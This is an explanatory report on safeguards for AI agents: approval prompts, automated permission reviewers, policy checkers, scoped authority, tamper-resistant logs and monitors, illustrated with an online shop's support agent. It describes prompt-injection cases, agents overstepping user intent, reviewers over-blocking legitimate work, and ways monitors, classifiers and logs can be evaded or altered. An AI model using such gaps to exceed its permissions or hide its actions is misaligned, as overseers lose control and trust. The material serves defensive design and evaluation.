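The rules reduced prompts but also reduced protection. After adjustment, people with rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The 14.5-point gap with the model-review group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, and neither was the time saved compared with approving every action.

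The rules failed mainly because people avoided making a decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. People approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically. For private information, "never" would have blocked all the overreach without blocking anything necessary, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. People didn't know in advance which requests would come up, so keeping the choice open was understandable.

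People who had written rules approved 67% of the requests they saw, while the group that reviewed every request approved 40% of the same kinds. The reason for this difference is less clear. People who chose "never" did not see the requests they had ruled out, so those who answered the prompts may have been more permissive. That can't explain the difference in total overreach blocked, because that figure also counts the automatic refusals.

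Yan's measure also counts every unrequested action as a failure. Almost everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, probably because they found it helpful. So some approvals show that people welcomed a little initiative, not that they missed a danger. The approvals for reading private messages (74% in the group with rules) are harder to explain this way, although nobody's real messages were involved.

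### Automated reviewers

Auto mode is now the usual way to run Claude Code. Anthropic made it the default for several subscription plans in August 2026, and from version 2.1.283 new interactive sessions on every plan start in it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it sorts actions:

1. Tools that only read or search run immediately, as do commands the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode ignores allow rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
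2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. A classifier, a language model with instructions about what to block, checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the action before deciding. In Anthropic's initial tests, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, while the two stages together blocked only 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

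The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and an injection on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier also lacks facts that may matter. If the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, for example, the classifier may have no way to determine whose job it is. By contrast, the automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex reads shortened tool results and can look things up.

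When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting a person for approval.

Independent tests have produced much worse results than Anthropic's. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced the main one, AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks to test newer versions of three products.

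| Test | Reviewer | Actions wrongly allowed | Actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real cases | Claude Code | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, planted commands | Claude Code | 11% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Claude Code | 81% | 20% |
| Yang and colleagues, November | Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 37% (19 of 52) |
| Yang and colleagues, November | Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 10% (12 of 116) |
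| Yang and colleagues, November | Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 31% (15 of 49) |

Some of the errors in April occurred because 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier. The classifier still allowed 70% of the actions that reached it and should have been blocked. In November, each product reviewed its own agent's actions, so the figures aren't a fair comparison of the three reviewers.

The results differ from Anthropic's mainly because the tests measure different things. Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous. In one AmPermBench task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent should delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't say so. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results, so in those cases the reviewers failed to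 guess what the user meant.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Wrongly allowed, before and after | Wrongly blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

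The "before" figures differ slightly from the earlier ones because the reviewers don't always give the same answer twice. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Clearly stating the limits therefore reduced the agents' mistakes and made the reviewers better at catching mistakes. In practice, users will often leave something out, and Yang and colleagues didn't test incomplete limits.

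Reviewers still made two kinds of error. Sometimes they lacked information. In a separate comparison across several models, reviewers that were given the limits but couldn't see tool results wrongly allowed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations, compared with 4% when they could see the results. Codex's reviewer sometimes made the other error. It identified that the user hadn't authorised an action but allowed it because it rated the risk as moderate. It did this for 16 of 30 such actions. A shop should not let low risk make up for missing permission, because even a £10 refund to the wrong person is a mistake.

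A stronger model did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code's reviewer on Claude Opus 5.5, the reviewer wrongly allowed only one of 24 actions, compared with 10 for the usual model. But this was because the model refused to give a detailed judgement, which Claude Code treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) also found that automated reviewers struggle when a command's danger isn't obvious. In one test, auto mode running with a substitute model blocked the harmful command in only 3.9% of dangerous tasks. It wrongly blocked actions in the matching harmless tasks at the same rate, so it showed no sign of telling the two apart. The version Anthropic ships might do better.

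Automated reviewers are therefore a good replacement for people who approve commands in a hurry, particularly when a command is dangerous no matter who asked for it. They are much less reliable when the decision depends on something only the user knows. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its testers' poor performance is consistent with this advice, because examining one important change is a different task from answering dozens of routine prompts.

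### Keeping approval from becoming routine

An approval gate that people click through may be worse than no gate if it makes a company feel safe enough to give an agent more power. Yan's participants reported feeling similarly in control under all three designs, even though the amount of overreach they blocked differed considerably.

One response is to use fewer gates and put them where people can make a real decision. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they review but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections are probably about how to write the code rather than safety, but they show that people engage with plans. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents confirm the goal and limits before starting, which would also give an automated reviewer the information it lacked in AmPermBench. Sandboxes make more actions harmless, which removes the need for other prompts.

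The evidence that fewer prompts make people more careful is mixed. Anthropic's testers did worse as prompts accumulated. In Yan's experiment, however, people who saw only the 10 prompts the model passed on, including all seven overreach actions, blocked no more overreach than people who saw 18. A day of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter. It seems safest to reduce prompts to save time, without assuming that people will examine the remaining ones properly.

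Another response is a scoped grant, which permits a limited set of actions for a limited time. CodeBuddy never requires permission to read files. Permission to edit them lasts for one session, while permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project. Even after a user has allowed a command that downloads documentation, CodeBuddy can prompt them again when a similar command also writes an unexpected file.

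Grants are dangerous when they are too broad. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a standing rule for shell commands, and many of these rules allowed the agent to run any script. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Salerno and colleagues warn against software that treats repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may have clicked "allow" when tired or facing a deadline. Yan's suggestion avoids this by having the software propose a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one frequent recipient, and letting the user decide whether to adopt it.

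IMDA advises organisations to check that human review remains effective by tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything, and very short response times may mean that they don't read the requests. Organisations can also look for individual reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's, train staff to recognise common agent failures, and make sure reviewers know enough about the subject to judge the agent's actions.

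The override rate is hard to interpret by itself. If a share d of requests are bad, reviewers catch a share c of those, and they wrongly reject a share f of the good ones, then

override rate = d × c + (1 − d) × f.

Suppose reviewers never reject a good request, so f = 0. An override rate of 3% could then mean that 3% of requests are bad and reviewers catch them all, or that 20% are bad and reviewers catch only 15% of those.

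The shop could find out by planting test requests, as Anthropic did in its experiment. Once a week, the software might show staff a refund for a parcel that the courier has marked as delivered, with the payment disabled. If staff approve most of these, the shop should redesign the screen or lower the agent's limits instead of just asking people to concentrate harder. If staff review 1,000 large refunds a year and 20 are wrong by an average of £120, catching 90% of the errors would leave a loss of £240, while catching 14%, about the share Anthropic's testers caught, would leave roughly £2,060.

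## Access control and rules enforced outside the model

The shop can tell the support agent never to refund more than £50 without asking staff, or it can give the agent a refund tool that rejects larger amounts. Like Replit's code freeze, the instruction works only if the model follows it. Willison advises developers to assume that anyone who can get malicious text into a model's input controls its tool calls as well as its words. On that assumption, an instruction gives no protection against an attacker, so software that the text can't influence has to enforce the limit.

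### Where a control takes effect

IMDA contrasts structural and rule-based controls, which follow fixed logic, with model-based and prompt-layer controls, which depend on a model's judgement. The shop could use any of them against large refunds:

| Type | How it would work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The agent has no payment key, so it can't pay anyone directly | The agent finds a key somewhere else |
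| Rule-based | Software rejects any refund above £50 | The rule has a gap, or a call bypasses the software |
| Model-based | Another model reviews refunds and flags suspicious ones | The reviewing model misjudges a refund |
| Prompt-layer | The agent's instructions forbid refunds above £50 | The agent misreads or ignores them |

IMDA recommends fixed logic where possible, especially for higher-risk actions. Prompts tend to vary between users, whereas a limit in the refund tool is the same for everyone. Model-based controls suit risks that are hard to reduce to rules, such as harmful content. Software can easily check an amount, but no simple rule can identify an insulting email. IMDA would add monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

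IMDA also considers it more robust to build a required order of steps into an agent's workflow than to describe it in a prompt. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* tests a system of this kind, Agent-C, on retail customer service and airline booking. When the model produces an action that breaks a rule, Agent-C discards the action and has the model generate another. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, compliance with the rules rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the utility score rose from 66.1% to 69.3%. GPT-5 improved by similar amounts. Newer models would probably break fewer rules without Agent-C. Even an agent that complies fully could still do harm that no written rule covers.

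### Whose authority the agent uses

When the support agent requests a customer record, the database checks the login sent with the request and returns the record only if that login is allowed to see it. The shop therefore has to choose whose login the agent uses.

| Authority | What the agent can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Whatever the shop allows the agent, whoever is asking | People can use the agent to get around their own limits |
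| The user's account | Whatever that user can do | A manager's request gives the agent all of the manager's powers |
| A limited grant | Only named actions, for a limited time | Many services offer only broad permissions |

Suppose the agent has its own login, which can read every record in a database. Dan, a temporary warehouse worker, is allowed to see parcel numbers but not home addresses. He asks the agent for a customer's address, saying he needs to check a label. The agent looks it up with its own login and gives it to him, even though Dan couldn't have looked it up with his.

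Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. A plausible request was enough for Dan, without a prompt injection. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* identifies a variant in multi-agent systems, where the request could come from an agent with few permissions.

To prevent this, the software should check the person's permissions as well as the agent's:

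allowed actions = agent's permissions ∩ requester's permissions ∩ actions the task requires.

For Dan, this leaves only parcel numbers. IMDA's similar rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have.

Refunds need a different rule. A customer has no right to take money from the shop's account, so the formula would never allow a refund. The agent has to use the shop's authority instead, within the limits that the refund controller enforces.

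IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique, verifiable identity tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department. Records should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a named user. Its permissions should be narrow and non-transferable, and should expire after a set time or session. Existing systems make this difficult because they usually fix permissions in advance and assume a single user, so they work poorly for agents that serve several people or create further agents.

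In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues make a related criticism of OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one service act on a user's account at another. If a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, OAuth might grant the agent permission to make transfers in general. They propose that giving an agent a task should authorise only the specific operations that the task implies.

IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, limits the authority it grants to its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total payment. Isolated hardware checks every action against this credential. Salaries and bank details stay inside the hardware. The agent sees only reference numbers, so it can't leak the salaries or bank details.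 IMDA gives no test results for the system.

### How a checker decides

A policy checker is software between an agent and its tools that compares each proposed call with a set of rules. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe one that would handle a refund like this:

1. The agent proposes a call to the refund tool, with an order number, an amount and a card.
2. The checker intercepts the call and finds the rules for that tool.
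3. It tests the "forbid" rules against the order number, amount and card. If one matches, it blocks the call.
4. It tests the "allow" rules. If one matches, the refund tool runs.
5. If no rule matches, it blocks the call by default.
6. After a block, it tells the agent why, so the agent can try another way. A rule can instead stop the agent or ask a person to decide.

AgentSpec, a rule language that Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a month before Progent, gives each rule a trigger, a condition and a response. A rule for the support agent, modelled on their example of a bank transfer, could be:

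```
rule @large_refund
trigger issue_refund
check
  order_refunds_above_50
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

The shop must write the condition as a short function that adds up the refunds on the order, including the proposed one. The response pauses the agent until a staff member agrees.

In AgentSpec, an action goes ahead unless a rule stops it, so this rule alone would allow a £20 refund to a thief's card. Progent's default is safer because a forgotten rule blocks an action instead of allowing it. With that default and a few more rules, the shop would get these results:

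| Proposed call | Deciding rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund £35 to the original card | Allow up to £50 per order | Allowed |
| Refund £35 on an order with an earlier £30 refund | Send totals above £50 to staff | Escalated |
| Refund £20 to a card number from the ticket | Forbid any card except the original | Blocked |
| Change a product's price | None | Blocked by default |

A checker protects only the calls that pass through it. Progent can run as a separate program in front of an agent's external tools. This requires no change to the agent's code, but Progent then can't check tools built into the agent. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SemaClaw* that permission checks belong in the software that runs the agent, not in optional wrappers around individual tools. Microsoft objects that developers now scatter their rules across prompts, application code, classifiers and policy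 engines. Its Agent Control Specification is an open format for putting these rules in one file that works with different agent software.

### Early results from Progent and AgentSpec

Progent writes a new policy for each task. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. A language model first writes a policy that allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails on the messaging service Slack, so the model then proposes adding tools for reading email and posting. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model limits posts to that name. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the checker blocks the attempt because no rule allows sending email.

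The model might be tricked into loosening the policy, so Progent checks every update. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A policy update can remove permissions without approval, but an update that adds any permissions requires approval. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, compares the new policy with the old one without using a language model. In the tests, only 6% of updates required approval.

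Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for both the agent and the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before.

However, every request for more permissions was approved automatically in these tests, to represent a careless user. The results therefore show that the model wrote good policies, but they don't show whether the approval step works. When the model's initial policy stayed fixed, 2.5% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded. None succeeded when a careful person, assumed to reject any malicious address, reviewed the initial policy and each expansion. By contrast, the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only about one dangerous command in seven.

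Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on risky instructions instead of injected ones, so their results aren't comparable with these attack rates. A coding agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 91% of the 364 left after excluding two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the fault being tested. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one alert in six was false.

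AgentSpec also stopped every hazardous task by a household robot, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. It prevented violations in all eight driving scenarios. Checking a rule's conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average, which is negligible compared with the 25 seconds a coding task takes. Wang and colleagues wrote the coding rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, so the results are good evidence that the language can express useful rules but weaker evidence that developers will think of the right ones in advance.

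### Limits that add up over a task

Progent checks each call separately, so it can miss harm that builds up from permitted calls. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an injected log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent is allowed to restart the service, but constant restarts keep the service unavailable.

RATION sets two kinds of limit before a task starts. A model extracts explicit limits from the user's request, such as a permitted recipient or a maximum total payment. It also assigns the request to a category whose limits are based on past runs of similar tasks. These category limits cover which tools the agent may use, how many calls it may make, how many of those calls may change something or contact a third party, and how much text the model may process. Ordinary software then enforces both kinds of limit.

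RATION blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool outside the list. Its limits on quantities are softer, and by default it sets them at the 95th percentile of past runs. If 95% of the shop's past missing-parcel tickets needed eight calls or fewer, RATION would prompt the agent to reconsider on the ninth call, then raise the limit by half, to twelve. A persistent agent can therefore continue, so the shop should make its maximum refund an explicit limit.

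Du and colleagues compared RATION with 13 other defences, including Progent. They used GPT-4.1 on every benchmark except DTap, where they used GPT-5.4. DTap covers 14 domains, and an automated attacker writes its attacks. AgentDyn consists of open-ended tasks in which the agent has to plan around what it finds.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeed: no defence / Progent / RATION | Tasks completed without attacks: no defence / Progent / RATION |
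|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% / 31.1% / 16.5% | 80.7% / 77.1% / 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% / 2.2% / 1.4% | 68.3% / 6.7% / 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% / 7.1% / 0.0% | 86.0% / 80.9% / 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% / 0.7% / 0.0% | 77.8% / 81.0% / 80.0% |

Progent did much worse in these tests than in its developers' own. It blocked few of DTap's attacks, and on AgentDyn it blocked almost everything, including legitimate work. RATION kept most of the agent's usefulness on all four benchmarks, but about one in six DTap attacks still succeeded.

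RATION also used fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) than Progent. In DTap's telecommunications tasks, RATION increased token use by 33%, while Progent increased it by about 160%. RATION uses an extra model only at the start, whereas Progent may call one after each step.

Most of the protection came from the explicit limits. On AgentDyn, these alone cut successful attacks from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding the tool lists reduced the rate to 5.9%. Adding the limits on quantities reduced it to 1.4%, but also lowered task completion under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%.

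The past runs came from the same benchmarks and contained no attacks. A shop's real logs could include attacks that nobody noticed, which would make the limits too loose. A ticket unlike any earlier one would fall into a catch-all category that permits every tool.

### A fixed rule set for commands

Yang's AgentTrust applies the same 170 hand-written rules to every task. They cover dangers such as deleting system files, exposing passwords and weakening database permissions. Before applying the rules, the program undoes common disguises, such as a delete command hidden in a variable. It then returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. The action runs after "allow" or "warn", while "review" sends it to a person or another policy. If the program fails, the verdict is "review", so a crash doesn't let a dangerous action through. By default, an action runs if no rule matches and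 nothing about it looks risky.

Yang tested the verdicts on 300 labelled actions and then on another 630. The table shows how often each method let a dangerous action run and how often it failed to allow a safe one.

| Method | Actions | Dangerous ones missed | Safe ones flagged | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denylist of 50 patterns | 300 | 88.4% | 0.0% | 0.05 ms |
| AgentTrust rules | 300 | 5.4% | 2.3% | 1.72 ms |
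| Rules and a model | 300 | 0.8% | 9.0% | 1,461 ms |
| AgentTrust rules | 630 | 6.4% | 2.1% | 2.04 ms |
| Rules and a model | 630 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 8.6 ms |

Adding a model to the rules catches most of the dangerous actions they miss, but interrupts more safe ones. Each call to the model takes over a second, though the median delay across the 630 actions is low because the rules had already blocked many of them. Without the step that undoes disguises, the rules missed 15.7% of the dangerous actions in the larger set.

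These results are probably too favourable, because when the larger set revealed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the action in the test. The tests covered actions one at a time, so they don't measure how often attacks succeed or tasks are completed. They also don't show whether AgentTrust's detector for dangerous sequences works, because no test action was part of a sequence. The shop could use the rules to check scripts, but not to check refund claims.

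### Who writes the rules

Hand-written rules can be very effective in a narrow setting. On ASB, they reduced the attack success rate to zero, compared with 3.9% for model-written rules. The model-written rules failed mainly when the attacker's tool closely resembled a legitimate one. A person who already knew the trusted tools could specify them in the rules. A few rules can also cover many cases. In the household robot test, a single AgentSpec rule about pouring liquids prevented 96 risky scenarios.

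Covering a wider range takes much more work. Increasing the number of rules from 22 to 68 raised AgentTrust's accuracy on the 300 actions from 44% to 94%. Going from 86 rules to 170 didn't improve accuracy on these actions, but Yang still found gaps when testing on other commands. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of Progent, whose guarantees depend on its policies being correct and complete.

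Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, an older model, write AgentSpec rules. These rules caught 87% of risky code in new cases and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios, while the hand-written rules prevented them in all eight. For the household robot, the paper reports 96% precision and 71% recall, so most interventions were correct but the rules missed 29% of the risky cases. The paper also describes the 96% as the share of risky cases stopped, which can't be right if recall was 71%.

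Some rules were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples, not similar ones. Another was too broad and banned pouring altogether, so the robot couldn't water a plant. A newer model might avoid these particular errors, but someone would still have to check its rules.

A model that writes rules can also be influenced by what it reads. Before it sees a tool's result, Progent's model decides whether the policy needs an update, but it reads the result when writing the update. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that an injection in the result could loosen the policy. The approval step in Progent's current version catches any loosening if the person approving it notices the problem. In Shi and colleagues' tests, attacks aimed at the updates raised the attack success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval.

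RATION's model reads only the request and the tool descriptions, which gives attackers fewer ways to influence it. Du and colleagues still found that attacks succeeded 15.7% of the time in the telecommunications tasks, mainly by exploiting tool descriptions that were assumed to be trustworthy. Restoring the original descriptions before each run reduced this to 1.2%.

Progent lets organisations combine the two approaches by placing hand-written rules above generated ones. Shi and colleagues state that the combination can never permit more than the hand-written rules do. Their procedure gives a weaker guarantee, because the generated rules apply whenever the hand-written ones neither allow nor forbid a call. A hand-written "allow" also overrides a generated "forbid". Organisations therefore need a hand-written rule forbidding anything that must never happen.

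The support agent has only five main actions, so the shop can write all its rules by hand. The customer and order change with each ticket, but software can look both up from the customer's login. A general assistant that takes any request can't have a short list of actions, so it is more practical to have a model write its rules within fixed prohibitions. In either case, the rules can't stop an attack that needs only permitted actions. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope, including those that persuade an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options.

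## Logging, monitoring and revising controls when the agent changes

The shop needs a log of what the agent did and why the software allowed it, so that staff can find mistakes that break no rule, such as a £35 refund for a parcel that did arrive. The log also helps staff repair the damage and work out who was responsible, but it doesn't stop the actions it records.

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber added a control after monitoring its employees' coding agents. The monitoring system found hundreds of cases in which passwords or access keys had left the company's network. Alerts often appeared after the damage had happened, so Uber added software that scans each prompt and blocks it if it seems to contain a credential. Of the 212 apparent credentials this software flagged, 206 were real.

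### What to record

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads customer records and sends an email that turns out to disclose private information. The log shows both actions, but not that a policy check blocked the agent's first draft, that the agent rewrote it, and that a person approved the second version. Without a record of those events, an investigator can't tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get around the rule.

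Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log holds. For example, the shop can't check that staff approved every refund above £50 if its log doesn't record who approved them.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems usually record inputs, outputs and timings, but less often record the agent's permissions or reasoning. Only a fifth of the developers in the survey of approval habits logged or audited their agents.

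For the support agent, a useful log would include:

| Action | What to record |
|---|---|
| Read customer records | Which record and fields, for which ticket, and under whose login |
| Send email | The recipient, the content, any blocked drafts, and who approved it |
| Issue refunds | The order, amount and destination, the rule applied, the approver, and the payment provider's response |
| Delete records | The customer's confirmation, the record's status before and after, and the date of permanent erasure |
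| Run scripts | The code, its input and output, and anything the sandbox blocked |
| Refuse a request | What the customer asked for and the agent's reason |

The last row lets the shop compare refusals between groups of customers, which it couldn't do from a log of tool calls alone.

An invented entry for a £180 refund could look like this:

```
entry:             20417
requested:         2026-12-01 14:06:32 UTC
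ticket:            8815 (customer 5120, logged in)
agent:             support-agent, model v3.2, instructions v14
action:            issue_refund(order 77310, £180.00, original card)
agent's reason:    "Parcel lost in transit" (agent's own claim)
data read:         order 77310; courier record 66204
rule applied:      refund policy v9: above £50, staff decide
earlier attempts:  none
approved by:       staff member 12, own login, 14:31:05 UTC
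result:            paid, provider reference R-58213
refunds on order:  £0.00 before, £180.00 after
previous entry:    fingerprint 9f3c...a1
```

The refund controller writes the log entry, so everything except the agent's reason comes from software or staff. IMDA warns that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so the shop should not treat the agent's reason as evidence that the parcel was lost.

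### Protecting the log

An agent that can edit its own log can hide a mistake, and so can an attacker who controls the agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that most agents write their logs to a simple text file that a malicious tool can overwrite. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that agents can't tamper with.

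Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

| Level | Protection | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Someone can change an entry without leaving a trace |
| 1 | Append-only | Software accepts new entries but won't delete or reorder old ones |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so an altered entry no longer matches the next |
| 3 | Signed | A secret key signs the entries, so an outsider can verify them without trusting the shop's systems |

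An attacker who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate every fingerprint. The shop should therefore store the latest fingerprint somewhere else and keep any signing key away from the agent. A signed log can still contain false entries if the agent supplies them.

Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and adds a signed, hash-chained record. This took a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, a small delay compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond. Aegis records which agent made a call, but not the full chain of agents that led to it. In systems with several agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping the records coherent.

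### Privacy and storage

A complete log may contain every customer's messages and personal details, which makes it an attractive target for thieves. Uber removes credentials from its records where it can, lets only security staff read the records, and keeps them for 13 months.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends giving different people different views of the logs. In the shop, developers might need detailed errors, while an auditor needs to know which rule versions and permissions were in force. A customer should see only the actions that concern her, the reasons given for them, and how to challenge them.

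Logs can also conflict with promises to delete data. The shop tells customers that it will delete their data within 44 days, but an append-only log would keep copies of their emails. The shop could put message contents in a separate store that it can erase, and keep only a customer number, a reference and a fingerprint in the log. Even these may count as personal data, so the log still needs an expiry date.

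Storage is less of a problem for text logs. If the shop handles 200 tickets a day and each produces 20 kilobytes of entries, a year's log takes about 1.5 gigabytes. Paying staff to read the log costs more than storing it.

### Alerts and automatic stops

Monitoring software reads the log and flags entries that need attention. It can apply fixed rules, look for unusual patterns, or use another model to judge what the agent did. Uber screens every session with a model that is cheap to run, then uses a stronger one to investigate suspicious sessions by reading the tools' source code, company policies and descriptions of known attacks.

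*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compares several kinds of monitor on agents that used mostly small, older models. One is a statistical monitor that learns what healthy runs look like and flags departures from them. Another is a set of fixed checks that recalculate totals from the tools' results and confirm that the agent made every required call.

| Monitor | Test | Caught | False alarms |
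|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's two models | Simulated company tasks | 28 of 42 attacks (67%) | 0 of 260 |
| Uber's two models | AgentDojo | 38 of 38 attacks | 3 of 55 |
| Dubey's statistical monitor | Agent failures | 54% | 17% |
| Dubey's fixed checks | The same failures | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| A model as judge | A separate labelled set | 55% | 5% |

False alarms matter a lot when failures are rare. Suppose two of the shop's 200 daily tickets go wrong. At the statistical monitor's rates, staff would get about one correct alert a day and 34 false ones. Fixed checks are much more practical here because the shop knows what a correct refund looks like. For example, software can check every refund confirmation email against the controller's record of payments.

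Benchmark results may not carry over to real use. Uber's system raised no false alarms on the simulated company tasks, but analysts found that 49% of its alerts in daily operation were false. Another 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, mostly the company's own security tests, and 34% were for real problems. Many of the false alarms came from long, complicated sessions that the system had escalated as a precaution.

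Some failures are hard to recognise even from a complete record. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well detectors rank failed runs above successful ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On coding tasks, the best detector averaged 0.818 while runs were in progress and scored 0.850 on finished runs. On simulated customer service, the best scores were 0.645 during runs and 0.665 afterwards. A weak score could mean that the log lacks the evidence or that the detector doesn't use it, so recording more won't necessarily help.

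An automatic stop needs a stricter threshold than an alert. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector for agents about to leak data, with a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless calls. At that threshold, 59% of the episodes in which the agent refused to leak anything contained at least one flag. If every flag stopped the agent, most of those episodes would end unnecessarily. Developers should therefore set the threshold by the share of episodes it would interrupt.

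IMDA recommends matching the response to the alert. The shop might use these:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| A script exceeds its time limit | Staff review it at the end of the week |
| An email confirms a refund that nobody paid | Staff correct it the same day |
| The controller rejects three refund requests on one ticket | Software pauses the ticket until staff have looked at it |
| The agent tries to open another customer's record | Software ends the session and alerts staff immediately |
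| Deletion requests reach ten times their usual rate | Software suspends the agent, and staff take over its tickets |

The last three responses work only if the software reads events as they happen. Uber's sensor collects records once an hour, which is enough for an investigation but too slow to interrupt an agent.

Detection can also trigger a repair. Dubey restarted failed runs from their last fact-gathering step, which fixed 45% of them, compared with 16% for simply trying again. This suits an agent that is still working out an answer, but rerunning the support agent wouldn't take back an email it had already sent.

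### When to derive the controls again

The shop chose its controls for a particular set of tools, permissions, data and model, so it should repeat the derivation when any of them changes:

| Change | Example | What to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | Web search | The risks of the new capability, and its combinations with existing ones |
| Wider permission | Automatic refunds up to £200 instead of £50 | The impact score and the daily limit |
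| New data source | Customers can attach PDFs | New routes for prompt injection, and new kinds of personal data |
| New model | A more capable model with the same tools and logins | Test results, the strength of the sandbox, and alert thresholds |

A new model is the easiest of these changes to overlook, because the list of permissions stays the same. But a model that is better at finding software flaws may escape a sandbox that contained its predecessor. Monitors may also stop working. When Dubey moved the statistical monitor to a different model without recalibrating it, it ranked runs no better than chance and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibration restored its performance, while the fixed checks worked on the new model unchanged.

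The risk register can also become outdated even if the agent doesn't change. Khoo and colleagues expect theirs to need continual updating as the field develops. IMDA also suggests a review when the agent's performance gets worse, the business changes or new regulations apply.

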